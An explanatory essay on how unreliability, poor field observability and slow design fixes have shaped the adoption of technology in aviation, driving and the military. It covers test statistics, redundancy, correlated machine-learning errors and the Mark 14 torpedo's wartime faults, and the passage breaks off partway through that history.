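# How unreliability has delayed new technology in aviation, transport and the military, and what this means for machine learning

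## Reliability, field observation and repair: the basic ideas

In aviation, transport and the armed forces, the adoption of a new technology depends on both how well it performs and what happens when it fails. It may fail too often, people in the field may be unable to see or explain the failures, and fixing them may take years. Reliability engineering deals with these problems.

An operator such as an airline, a railway or a navy may refuse a technology that performs better than the old one when it works, because the operator has to run a timetable or fight a battle with whatever equipment is fit for use that day. A weapon that hits its target every time is of little value if it is rarely ready to fire. For that reason OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), the manual of the US Navy's operational test force, gives readiness the same importance as effectiveness.

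Better performance does not bring better reliability. According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Guide for Achieving Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* (2005), the speed, range and firepower of weapons improved dramatically while reliability problems persisted. In one sample of defence systems, 41% of those in operational tests between 1985 and 1990 met their reliability requirements, compared with 20% between 1996 and 2000.

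The consequences of unreliability are gravest in safety-critical systems, those whose failure in use can kill or injure people or do serious damage. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors as its standard examples.

### How often a system fails, and for how long

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers often measure it by the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next. If failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−t/MTBF). A radio with an MTBF of 50 hours therefore has only a 37% chance of lasting 50 hours, though it has an 82% chance of completing a 10-hour job.

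Because reliability is defined "under stated conditions", a reliability figure holds only for conditions like those in which engineers measured it. A new climate or a heavier workload can make the figure useless. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody had designed them to stop a car in that distance.

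Availability is the share of time a system is fit for use. It depends on repair time as well as on the failure rate:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

A machine with an MTBF of 50 hours has an availability of 50/60, or 83%, if each repair takes 10 hours, and 50/200, or 25%, if each repair takes 150 hours. It breaks down equally often per hour of running in both cases, but an operator with 100 such machines would have about 83 usable at any moment with the short repair and only 25 with the long one.

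Quite different machines can also have the same availability, as the US Army manual *TM 5-698-1* illustrates. The last column here assumes random failures at a constant rate.

| MTBF | Mean repair time | Availability | Chance of finishing a 10-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 10 hours | 83% | 82% |
| 50 hours | 150 hours | 25% | 82% |
| 500 hours | 100 hours | 83% | 98% |

The owner of a fleet of delivery vans might not mind whether a van has an MTBF of 50 hours and takes 10 hours to repair, or has an MTBF of 500 hours and takes 100 hours to repair. The crew of an aircraft ten hours from landing would mind a great deal, because they can't do a workshop repair in flight. A missile or torpedo can't be repaired after launch, so OPTEVFOR generally measures the availability of such weapons before launch and their reliability afterwards.

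A system's availability figure depends on what counts as repair time. Adams (2016), in the NASA reference note *Availability*, separates "inherent" availability, which counts only the time mechanics spend on corrective repair, from "operational" availability, which also includes scheduled maintenance, waiting for parts and administrative delay. If a spare part takes 140 hours to arrive, a 10-hour repair counts as 10 hours in the inherent figure and 150 hours in the operational one. Designers control the inherent figure, but much of the operational figure is outside their control. The cause of low availability can't be identified from the figure alone. OPTEVFOR tells its testers to look for the cause separately because a shortage of parts calls for more spares on the ship, while frequent breakdowns call for work on the design.

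### Reliability and safety

Safety is the absence of accidents, which Leveson defines as events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A train whose equipment applies the brakes whenever a signal is missing or doubtful is safe but unreliable, because it rarely hits anything but is usually late. Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she also notes that a gun is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but far less safe.

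Reliability and safety can conflict. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a system "fail-safe" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A train can easily achieve this by stopping, because standing still is usually harmless. But each unnecessary stop makes the train less reliable, so the railway has to decide how many to accept.

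An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so its safety depends on continued function much more directly than a railway's does, and its designers have to keep it working after something breaks. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. The usual methods include backup systems and physical separation to keep one failure from causing another.

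### Seeing and explaining failures in the field

Field observability is how well users and makers can tell, from equipment in service, whether it has failed and why. A failure can be easy to notice but hard to explain, or the reverse.

A latent fault is one that nobody has noticed yet. Backup equipment is especially prone to latent faults because nobody relies on it until the main system fails. The FAA uses the term "exposure time" for the time between when an item was last known to be working and when it is next known to be working. Suppose a backup pump fails on average once in 10,000 hours and gives no sign of it. If mechanics test the pump every 10 hours, it will be broken about 0.05% of the time. If they test the same pump every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 5% of the time. Warning lights and easy inspection, both among the FAA's fail-safe design techniques, can shorten the exposure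 time.

A warning device can fail by staying silent when something is wrong, or by giving a false alarm, which is a warning or detection when nothing is wrong or nothing is there. The Department of Defense points out that a crew who abandon a mission because of a false alarm have lost the mission just as surely as if the equipment had broken.

A reported failure that the workshop cannot reproduce is usually called "no fault found". Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* explains that the item may have been working all along, or it may have a real fault that the workshop missed. The item typically goes back into service without anyone knowing which. One estimate cited there is that these cases cost airlines $200,000 a year for each aircraft.

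Baker (2019) describes how this happens in aircraft maintenance. The cause of a reported fault is inside a wiring harness, but mechanics blame the electronic unit connected to it and replace the unit, so the fault comes back. Some units do have a defect, but the workshop's tests miss it, and these "rogue" units move repeatedly between aircraft and workshop.

Software can have the same problem. Avižienis and colleagues call most of the design faults left in large programs "elusive" because they take effect only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which engineers may find very hard to recreate.

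### Repairing one unit and fixing the design

"Repair" covers two activities that can take very different amounts of time. Unit repair returns one failed item to working order. A design fix changes the design, software or model to stop a kind of failure from recurring across the fleet. A mechanic who replaces a cracked bracket with an identical new one has done a unit repair, and the new bracket may also crack, as may every other bracket of that pattern. For a design fix, engineers have to find out why the brackets crack, draw and test a better one, and get it installed on every machine. The difference is even greater with software. Restarting a frozen computer restores service within minutes, but the fault remains in every copy of the program until the maker issues a corrected version.

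The availability formula covers only unit repair. A slow design fix leads to more failures. Suppose one kind of failure occurs once in 10,000 operating hours and a fleet runs for 1,000 hours a day, so that operators see one such failure about every ten days. If the design fix takes a month, they will have three failures. If it takes two years, they will have 73, or more if the fleet is growing.

Poor observability lengthens that period, because engineers cannot start on a design fix until somebody notices the failures and sees that they are related. Under-reporting also makes a machine look more reliable than it is. If crews notice only one failure in five, a machine with a true MTBF of 50 hours appears to have one of 250, and its maker has little reason to assign engineers to it. Frequent failures make both repair and diagnosis slower. They fill the workshops, so each unit waits longer,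 and they add so many complaints to the records that a pattern is harder to spot.

However, rare failures are not always easier to deal with. They give engineers few examples to study, and demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a great deal of operating time. Engineers often first discover such failures through service experience, the accumulated record of a design in real use.

### What operators and regulators do about it

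Unreliability can delay adoption, as operators put off buying equipment or a regulator withholds approval until it has a better record. It can also restrict adoption, so that the technology enters service only under conditions where its failures are rarer or less harmful. The National Academies give the example of a driverless car that may run only by day and on dry freeways. Unreliability can also lead operators to withdraw equipment already in service, temporarily or permanently.

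An operator may also adopt a technology despite its unreliability. It may judge that a machine that often breaks down is better than none, or it may buy enough spare units and hire enough mechanics to keep as many running as it needs. A single technology can go through several of these outcomes, for instance if an operator withdraws it and later brings it back under restrictions.

The same failure rate can lead to different outcomes because people accept different amounts of risk in different settings. The National Academies call the socially acceptable level "tolerable risk" and note that it differs between commercial and military use of the same aircraft. It also changes as a technology matures. The Wright brothers accepted dangers in flying that would be unacceptable today. Price, law and competition also affect adoption, so a long delay alone does not show that unreliability was the cause.

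### Machine learning

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build a system that recognises pedestrians, for example, engineers collect many images and label what is in them. A training program then compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, to reduce the error. The finished model can classify new images, but its accuracy on them depends on how well the training data covered such cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The National Academies describe a drone with a learned controller that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it. Existing methods have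 difficulty determining whether the training data covers a new input, so a shift can go unnoticed.

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can in principle trace the error to the line of code responsible and correct it. A learned model's code mostly multiplies and adds parameters, and the same code runs whether the answer is right or wrong. The model's ability to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post depends on a vast number of parameters that training adjusted together, and engineers usually cannot identify a single one as the mistake. The National Academies conclude that engineers cannot inspect the internals of a large model to detect its errors or the gaps in its coverage, although researchers are looking for ways to extract explanations from the parameters. A common design fix is to add examples of the missed case to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining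 can alter many parameters at once, so engineers also have to check that the model still handles the cases it got right before.

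## Statistical theory: how much evidence proves a system reliable

A new system has little or no service experience, so buyers and regulators have to judge its reliability mainly from tests. The rarer its failures have to be, the more testing they need. A few weeks of testing is enough for a radio that is allowed to fail every few hundred hours, but no practical test is long enough for a flight-control computer.

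### The zero-failure bound

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), the same formula that gave the radio its 37% chance of lasting 50 hours. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

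e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a system would run for n hours without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. By this standard, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure could still fail three times in every 1,000 hours, an MTBF of only 333 hours. To show an MTBF of 1,000 hours, testers need 3,000 hours without a failure. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 4,700 hours in total to support the same claim.

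In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive a rule for predicting how long a system will keep running. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the system, then after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of running for the same length of time again, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another ten times that length. An assessor who starts with good reasons for confidence can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons and very little on the test.

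### The billion-hour problem

Aviation authorities want each critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. The zero-failure bound requires three times as much, or about 342,000 years of operation without a failure for one unit. A thousand units running at the same time would need 342 years.

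In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail once if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that a test programme could rarely afford more than ten.

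Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's wait falls to 1.3 years. But a digital flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so the wait is still 1.1 million years. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now run very extensive simulated tests. They argue that the main doubt is then whether the test itself is correct, since an error in the simulator, or in the program that marks each answer right or wrong, can invalidate any number of simulated hours.

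Engineers can avoid long tests of mechanical parts by overloading them. If a bracket holds under a load far beyond anything it will meet in service, they can expect it to hold under normal loads. This method does not work for software, because software fails on particular combinations of events, and a program that handles a difficult input correctly may still fail on one that looks easy.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence a developer might offer. One is a good track record. If a company's last ten products all met the target and the assessor has no other information, the next one still has a 1-in-12 chance of missing it, which is far too high for a safety-critical system. Another is mathematical proof that a program matches its specification. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ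 from the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind does, but they judged that it would still fall far short of a billion hours.

Software may still be reliable even if nobody can prove it in advance. American telephone switches containing complex programs reportedly kept within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but nobody could have known this before the switches had been in use for a long time. The limit on what engineers can prove depends on the system and the evidence available, and Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal one. A protection program of a few lines is a much easier case than an air traffic control network. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that aviation gets round the problem largely by changing its designs slowly and relying on service experience with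 earlier ones.

### How far a driverless car must drive

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound outside aviation is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The probability R that a given mile passes without a death is therefore 1 − 0.0000000109. The probability of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives

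n = ln(0.05)/ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

The shortcut of 3 divided by the failure rate gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. That fleet was larger than any known in 2016, though Waymo's driverless cars have since covered a distance of this order in service. The target is much easier than aviation's, since driving that distance at 25 miles per hour takes 11 million hours, less than 1/270 of the failure-free hours that the bound requires of an aircraft system.

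The figure depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.
- The risk is the same on every mile, so the software must not change during the test and the test roads must resemble those on which the cars will be used. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers all American driving. A car that keeps to dry city streets needs a different one.
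- The human death rate is known exactly and stays put. In fact it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.
- Each death is a separate event, although one crash can kill several people.

Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a 50% chance, the distance is 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the 5-billion figure because it relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection has limited force here because about 43 deaths would occur over that distance, and the 275-million figure does not use the approximation.

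Less serious events provide evidence much sooner. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure distances are only 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. A developer could therefore establish its cars' crash rate years before their death rate. But a car that avoids most minor collisions might still have rare, severe crashes of a kind that human drivers don't have, so a low crash rate is only indirect evidence of a low death rate.

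### Redundancy and common-cause failure

If engineers can't test a whole system to the required level, they can try to build it from parts they can test. Redundancy means installing more parts than the job needs so that the system survives the loss of one. Suppose each of two channels has a 0.0001 chance of failing during a flight and either can do the job alone. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 0.00000001. Testers can establish the figure for one channel with about 30,000 failure-free flights, and adding the second channel lowers the calculated chance of failure by another factor of 10,000 without any more testing.

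The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a flood, a shared power supply or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both channels. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its risk-assessment handbook. The model assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel together. For the two channels above, the results are:

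| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of losing both channels | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000001 | 10,000 times |
| 1% | 0.000001 | 99 times |
| 5% | 0.000005 | 20 times |
| 50% | 0.00005 | 2 times |

If only one failure in twenty has a common cause, the pair is 500 times more likely to fail than simple multiplication would predict. Adding a third or fourth channel hardly helps, because the common cause disables those too. The model is crude because it assumes that every common cause disables all the channels, whereas the NRC's own risk models also allow for causes that disable only some of them.

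Engineers can limit the shared causes of physical faults by putting the channels in separate boxes with separate power supplies. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults in such channels are independent. Separation does not help with design faults, because two computers running the same program will both give the wrong answer when they receive an input that triggers a fault.

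One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of the program and to choose the output by a vote among the versions. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini interpret the experiments as showing that diversity improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

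Part of the reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. But versions can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on only one input in a million.

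Developers can't confirm independence with a short test either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, while two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Developers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 0.00000003 per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher. To rule out rare joint failures, they would have to test the whole system for as long as a system with only one version.

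### Two models trained on similar data

The same problem arises when a designer uses one machine-learning model to check another. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) points out that a learned component's behaviour depends essentially on its data. A gap in that data can therefore be a common cause of failure. If two teams train pedestrian detectors on collections that both lack people pushing bicycles at night, both detectors may miss such a person, however different their code is.

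*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and found that the two often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a designer who picks the two best models available may get a pair with unusually similar weaknesses. However, the study tested models on written questions, a very different task from controlling a vehicle.

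Voting among many models can be less accurate than expected for the same reason. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

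*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared defect, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Engineers of a safety-critical system should therefore not multiply the failure rates of two similar models to estimate how often both will fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the same warning about software agents that run on the same model. If two models each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and share half of those misses, the pair still misses about one in 20,000. A camera model is likely to share fewer failures with a different kind of channel, such as a radar with a simple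 braking rule, than with another camera model, but engineers would still have to measure how many.

### Reliability growth

The calculations so far have assumed a fixed design. In practice, engineers find faults during testing and early service and remove them. Reliability growth is the resulting fall in the failure rate. In 1964 an engineer named Duane, who was tracking tests of aircraft accessories, noticed a regular pattern: when he plotted the total number of failures against the total hours of testing, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. The mathematician Larry Crow later turned this into a probability model, which the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) calls the Crow-AMSAA model the industry standard in American defence procurement. It gives the failure rate after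 T hours of testing as

λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

Here μ sets the scale, and β determines whether the system is improving (β < 1), has a constant failure rate (β = 1) or is getting worse (β > 1). This β is unrelated to the beta-factor model. The expected number of failures up to time T is μT^β.

Suppose a system has 10 failures in its first 100 hours of testing and β is 0.6. The formula gives an MTBF of about 17 hours at that point. After 1,000 hours of testing and repair the MTBF is 42 hours, and after 10,000 hours it is 105. Each tenfold increase in testing multiplies the MTBF by only 2.5, so reaching an MTBF of 1,000 hours would take about 2.8 million hours of testing.

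Returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and each matters less. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total test time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to data from another program and extended it to aviation's target. On that curve, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

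The Crow-AMSAA model is also a simplification. Its curve is smooth, but a real design improves in steps when engineers install changes. It assumes that conditions stay the same, but the National Research Council notes that MTBF can be considerably higher in laboratory tests than in later field tests.

Most growth models also assume that repairs work, or at least that bad repairs average out. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unsafe for critical software, because a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without failure. Pan and colleagues treat retraining a machine-learning model as this kind of repair, and warn that evidence about reliability expires when the model changes. A developer who retrains a driverless car's software after 200 million failure-free miles can't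 add the next 75 million and claim to have reached RAND's figure of 275 million.

### The cost of slow recognition and slow fixes

Users suffer more failures when design fixes are slow and when failures are hard to observe. In an invented example that combines both problems, a fault occurs on average once per 10,000 flying hours in a fleet that flies 20,000 hours a month, so it causes an average of two failures a month. Engineers need three recognised reports before they can diagnose it.

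If crews and mechanics recognise only one failure in four, engineers wait six months for their three reports, and 12 failures occur in that time. If the design fix then takes 12 months, another 24 failures occur, for a total of 36. If crews and mechanics recognise every failure, engineers have their three reports after six weeks and only three failures. If the design fix then takes one month, two more failures occur, for a total of 5.

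| Failures recognised | Time to design and install the fix | Total failures | Time until the fault is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 12 months | 36 | 18 months |
| All | 12 months | 27 | 13.5 months |
| One in four | 1 month | 14 | 7 months |
| All | 1 month | 5 | 2.5 months |

The fault is equally frequent in all four cases. In this fleet, a quicker fix prevents more failures than better recognition does, but this depends on the size of the fleet. The number of failures before diagnosis is three divided by the share of failures that people recognise, however many aircraft are flying, while the number during the fix grows with the fleet. With ten times as many aircraft, 240 failures would occur during the 12-month fix, but there would still be 12 before diagnosis. For a handful of prototypes, poor recognition would be the greater problem. The illustration assumes that operators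 keep flying while they wait and that the first fix works.

### Whether buyers and regulators act on the numbers

A system's failure rate is not enough to predict whether a buyer will accept it. American defence rules require a system to reach a specified reliability before the military buys it, yet the National Research Council found that the services often fielded systems that had not demonstrated adequate reliability, because they saw deploying new technology as urgent.

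Regulators also differ in how they use statistics. The industry's guidance on airborne software sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods do not give trustworthy enough results. By contrast, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

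Littlewood and Strigini had hoped their argument would make people more cautious about depending on complex software. In 2011 they reported that some engineers were instead citing it to argue that the authorities had been right to certify aircraft software without a demonstration of its reliability, because nobody could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

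## Military case histories: torpedoes, vacuum-tube electronics and the Patriot missile

Successful tests prove nothing about a fault that the tests cannot reveal. The US Navy entered the war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 submarine torpedo, which had come through years of trials. In combat it ran too deep, sometimes exploded too early, and often failed to explode when it hit. The Navy took 21 months to find and fix all three faults. Because it had adopted the torpedo long before discovering them, unreliability delayed the weapon's effective use rather than its entry into service.

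A case history like this one can show how a fault escaped the tests, why users' reports failed to convince the designers, and what finally convinced them. Readers cannot infer from it how often such failures happen, because historians write about notorious failures and seldom about equipment that worked. Much of the Mark 14's history also comes from submariners and the bureau they blamed, who disagree on important points.

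### Tests that could not reveal the faults

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed the Mark 14 at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. The torpedo could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots, carrying roughly a quarter of a ton of explosive. Its most ambitious part was a magnetic exploder, the Mark 6, which the station began work on in 1922. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history, navies were strengthening the sides of their warships against torpedoes, but a charge that went off underneath could break a ship's unprotected bottom. The exploder was supposed to sense the change in the earth's magnetic field near a steel hull and fire as the torpedo passed below. It also had a contact mechanism, which fired if the torpedo struck the ship.

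In May 1926 Newport sank an old submarine in a test of the magnetic exploder. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, counts two live shots, one of which failed. Newport did not fire another live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a target before the war.

A torpedo cost about $10,000, so the Navy wanted its practice torpedoes back. Crews replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated. They also set the torpedo to pass under the target, to avoid damaging either one. According to Cox (2017), in *H-008-3*, an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and the Navy counted a run as a success if the torpedo went under the ship. These runs could not test the contact exploder, because the torpedo did not hit the target, or the magnetic exploder, because its sensor had been removed. No one measured how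 far under the ship the torpedo had gone.

Newport measured depth on its own range, but with an instrument that had the same kind of error as the torpedo. The Mark 14's depth control relied on water pressure. When the torpedo was moving fast, the water flowing past it lowered the pressure at the tail, where the sensing port was, below that of still water at the same depth. The depth control therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Newport's recorder, mounted in the exercise head, also measured pressure, at a point where the flow lowered the reading by almost the same amount. It therefore showed the torpedo running at the depth the crew had set.

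Frederick Milford gives this explanation in his history of American torpedoes, published by the Naval Submarine League in the 1990s. He notes that lowering the recorder into still water would not have exposed the error, which appeared only at speed. The error grew with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. In redundancy terms, the depth control and the recorder were two channels with a common-cause failure.

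As an independent check on depth, Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, where the height of the hole showed how deep the torpedo had run. But nets were awkward to hang and did not stay straight in a current, and when a net and the recorder disagreed, staff trusted the recorder. Meanwhile the Bureau was fitting heavier warheads, eventually raising the charge from 507 to 668 pounds, without making the exercise head equally heavy. The extra weight made war torpedoes run deeper than practice ones.

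The Navy had early evidence that its torpedoes were faulty. In 1938 a destroyer command in California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned in a practice. Many had hit the bottom in 90 feet of water and surfaced with mud on their exercise heads. The Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to this evidence. In 1939 Newport reported that the magnetic exploder was going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the device properly. Newport's depth tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands.

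Secrecy removed another source of evidence. Until the summer of 1941 the Bureau issued the fleet a dummy exploder that lacked only the magnetic feature, and most officers did not know the real one existed. Practice runs under target ships could have given the magnetic exploder hundreds of trials. The secrecy gained little, since Britain, Germany and Italy had all developed their own magnetic exploders.

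### Three faults found one at a time

Captains saw the results at once. On 24 December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes, the last four from an ideal position, and none hit. Matthews, relying on a television documentary, reports that submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks during the first weeks of the defence of Luzon and sank three ships.

In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor. It carried out no test firings and concluded that the crews were maintaining and firing the torpedoes badly. A staff officer who was there later recalled that the team's leader had found no fault in the crews' procedures and had himself set a torpedo's gyroscope backwards during the drill, though this is one man's memory of a quarrel. The Bureau's explanation was plausible, because a torpedo that passes under a ship looks, from a periscope, just like one that was badly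 aimed.

New tests at Newport in February and March confirmed an error of four feet, which the Bureau attributed to the light exercise heads. On 20 June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired through fishing nets and found an error of about 11 feet. The Bureau objected to his method, so he repeated the test and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau told the fleet that the torpedo ran ten feet too deep. By the time of Lockwood's test, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat.

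Once captains knew the size of the error, they could correct for it by setting a shallower depth. Engineers took longer to fix the design, which they did by moving the pressure port to the torpedo's flooded interior, where the flow did not disturb it.

Torpedoes at the right depth now passed close enough to ships to set off the magnetic exploder, and captains began to report early explosions. Deep running had hidden this fault. The exploder had also hidden some of the deep running, because a torpedo aimed at a ship's side might pass underneath and explode anyway, and the captain would record a hit. In early 1942 the Bureau had also advised setting torpedoes to run ten feet below the keel. Because they ran ten feet deeper than set, they were often too deep for the exploder to work or for an explosion to do much harm.

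Whether a torpedo exploded early depended partly on where the submarine was. The exploder detected changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field around a ship, which behaves differently where the earth's field is steep than where it is nearly level. Most of the testing took place at the magnetic latitude of Newport, where the earth's field dips at about 60 degrees. Much of the Pacific war was fought nearer the magnetic equator, where the exploder was less reliable. In machine learning, this kind of difference between the conditions in testing and in use is called distribution shift.

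Nobody knew how often the exploder fired early. Submariners put it at about 10% of shots and the Bureau at no more than 2%. An explosion 50 feet short of a ship can look like a hit through a periscope. On 9 April 1943 the captain of Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers at short range. Cox writes that seven would have hit if they had not exploded early, and that the attack lightly damaged only one carrier. Lockwood, by then in command at Pearl Harbor, gathered such reports and decoded Japanese radio messages describing early explosions. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic feature switched off. Most accounts date the order to 24 June 1943, though *Torpedoes* places it a month later. Submarines in the Southwest Pacific kept using the feature for at least several more months, because their commander, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie,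 had helped to develop it and feared that the Navy would abandon it for good.

Switching it off left the torpedoes dependent on the contact exploder alone, and reports of duds rose. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa attacked one of Japan's largest tankers. Two early hits exploded and stopped the ship. Over the next two hours Tinosa's captain, Dan Daspit, fired at the motionless tanker from positions he chose, mostly one torpedo at a time, and recorded repeated hits that had no effect. He watched one torpedo strike the side, turn and leap out of the water. In his patrol report, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, he wrote, "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this." He had fired 15 torpedoes by the time a destroyer arrived, and he took his last remaining one home for examination.

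The attack was close to a controlled experiment. The target was stationary, so nobody could blame an error in its estimated speed or course, and the crew both saw and heard the torpedoes hit. Earlier duds had rarely been so easy to identify. Tunny's crew could confirm one only because sailors on the Japanese tanker ran to where it hit.

Mechanics at Pearl Harbor examined Daspit's remaining torpedo and found nothing wrong with it, because the fault appeared only on impact. Lockwood therefore had three torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. Two exploded, and a crew recovered the third and took it apart. The exploder's firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a square hit at 46 knots, the shock bent the pin's guides, so the pin jammed or struck too weakly. Glancing hits were gentler, so the torpedo was most likely to fail on the square hits that captains had trained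 to make.

The same mechanism had worked in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. The new torpedo ran at 46 knots, which almost doubled the forces in a square hit, and nobody had tested the mechanism at that speed against a hard target. Captains began aiming for oblique hits as a stopgap, while workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing-pin parts.

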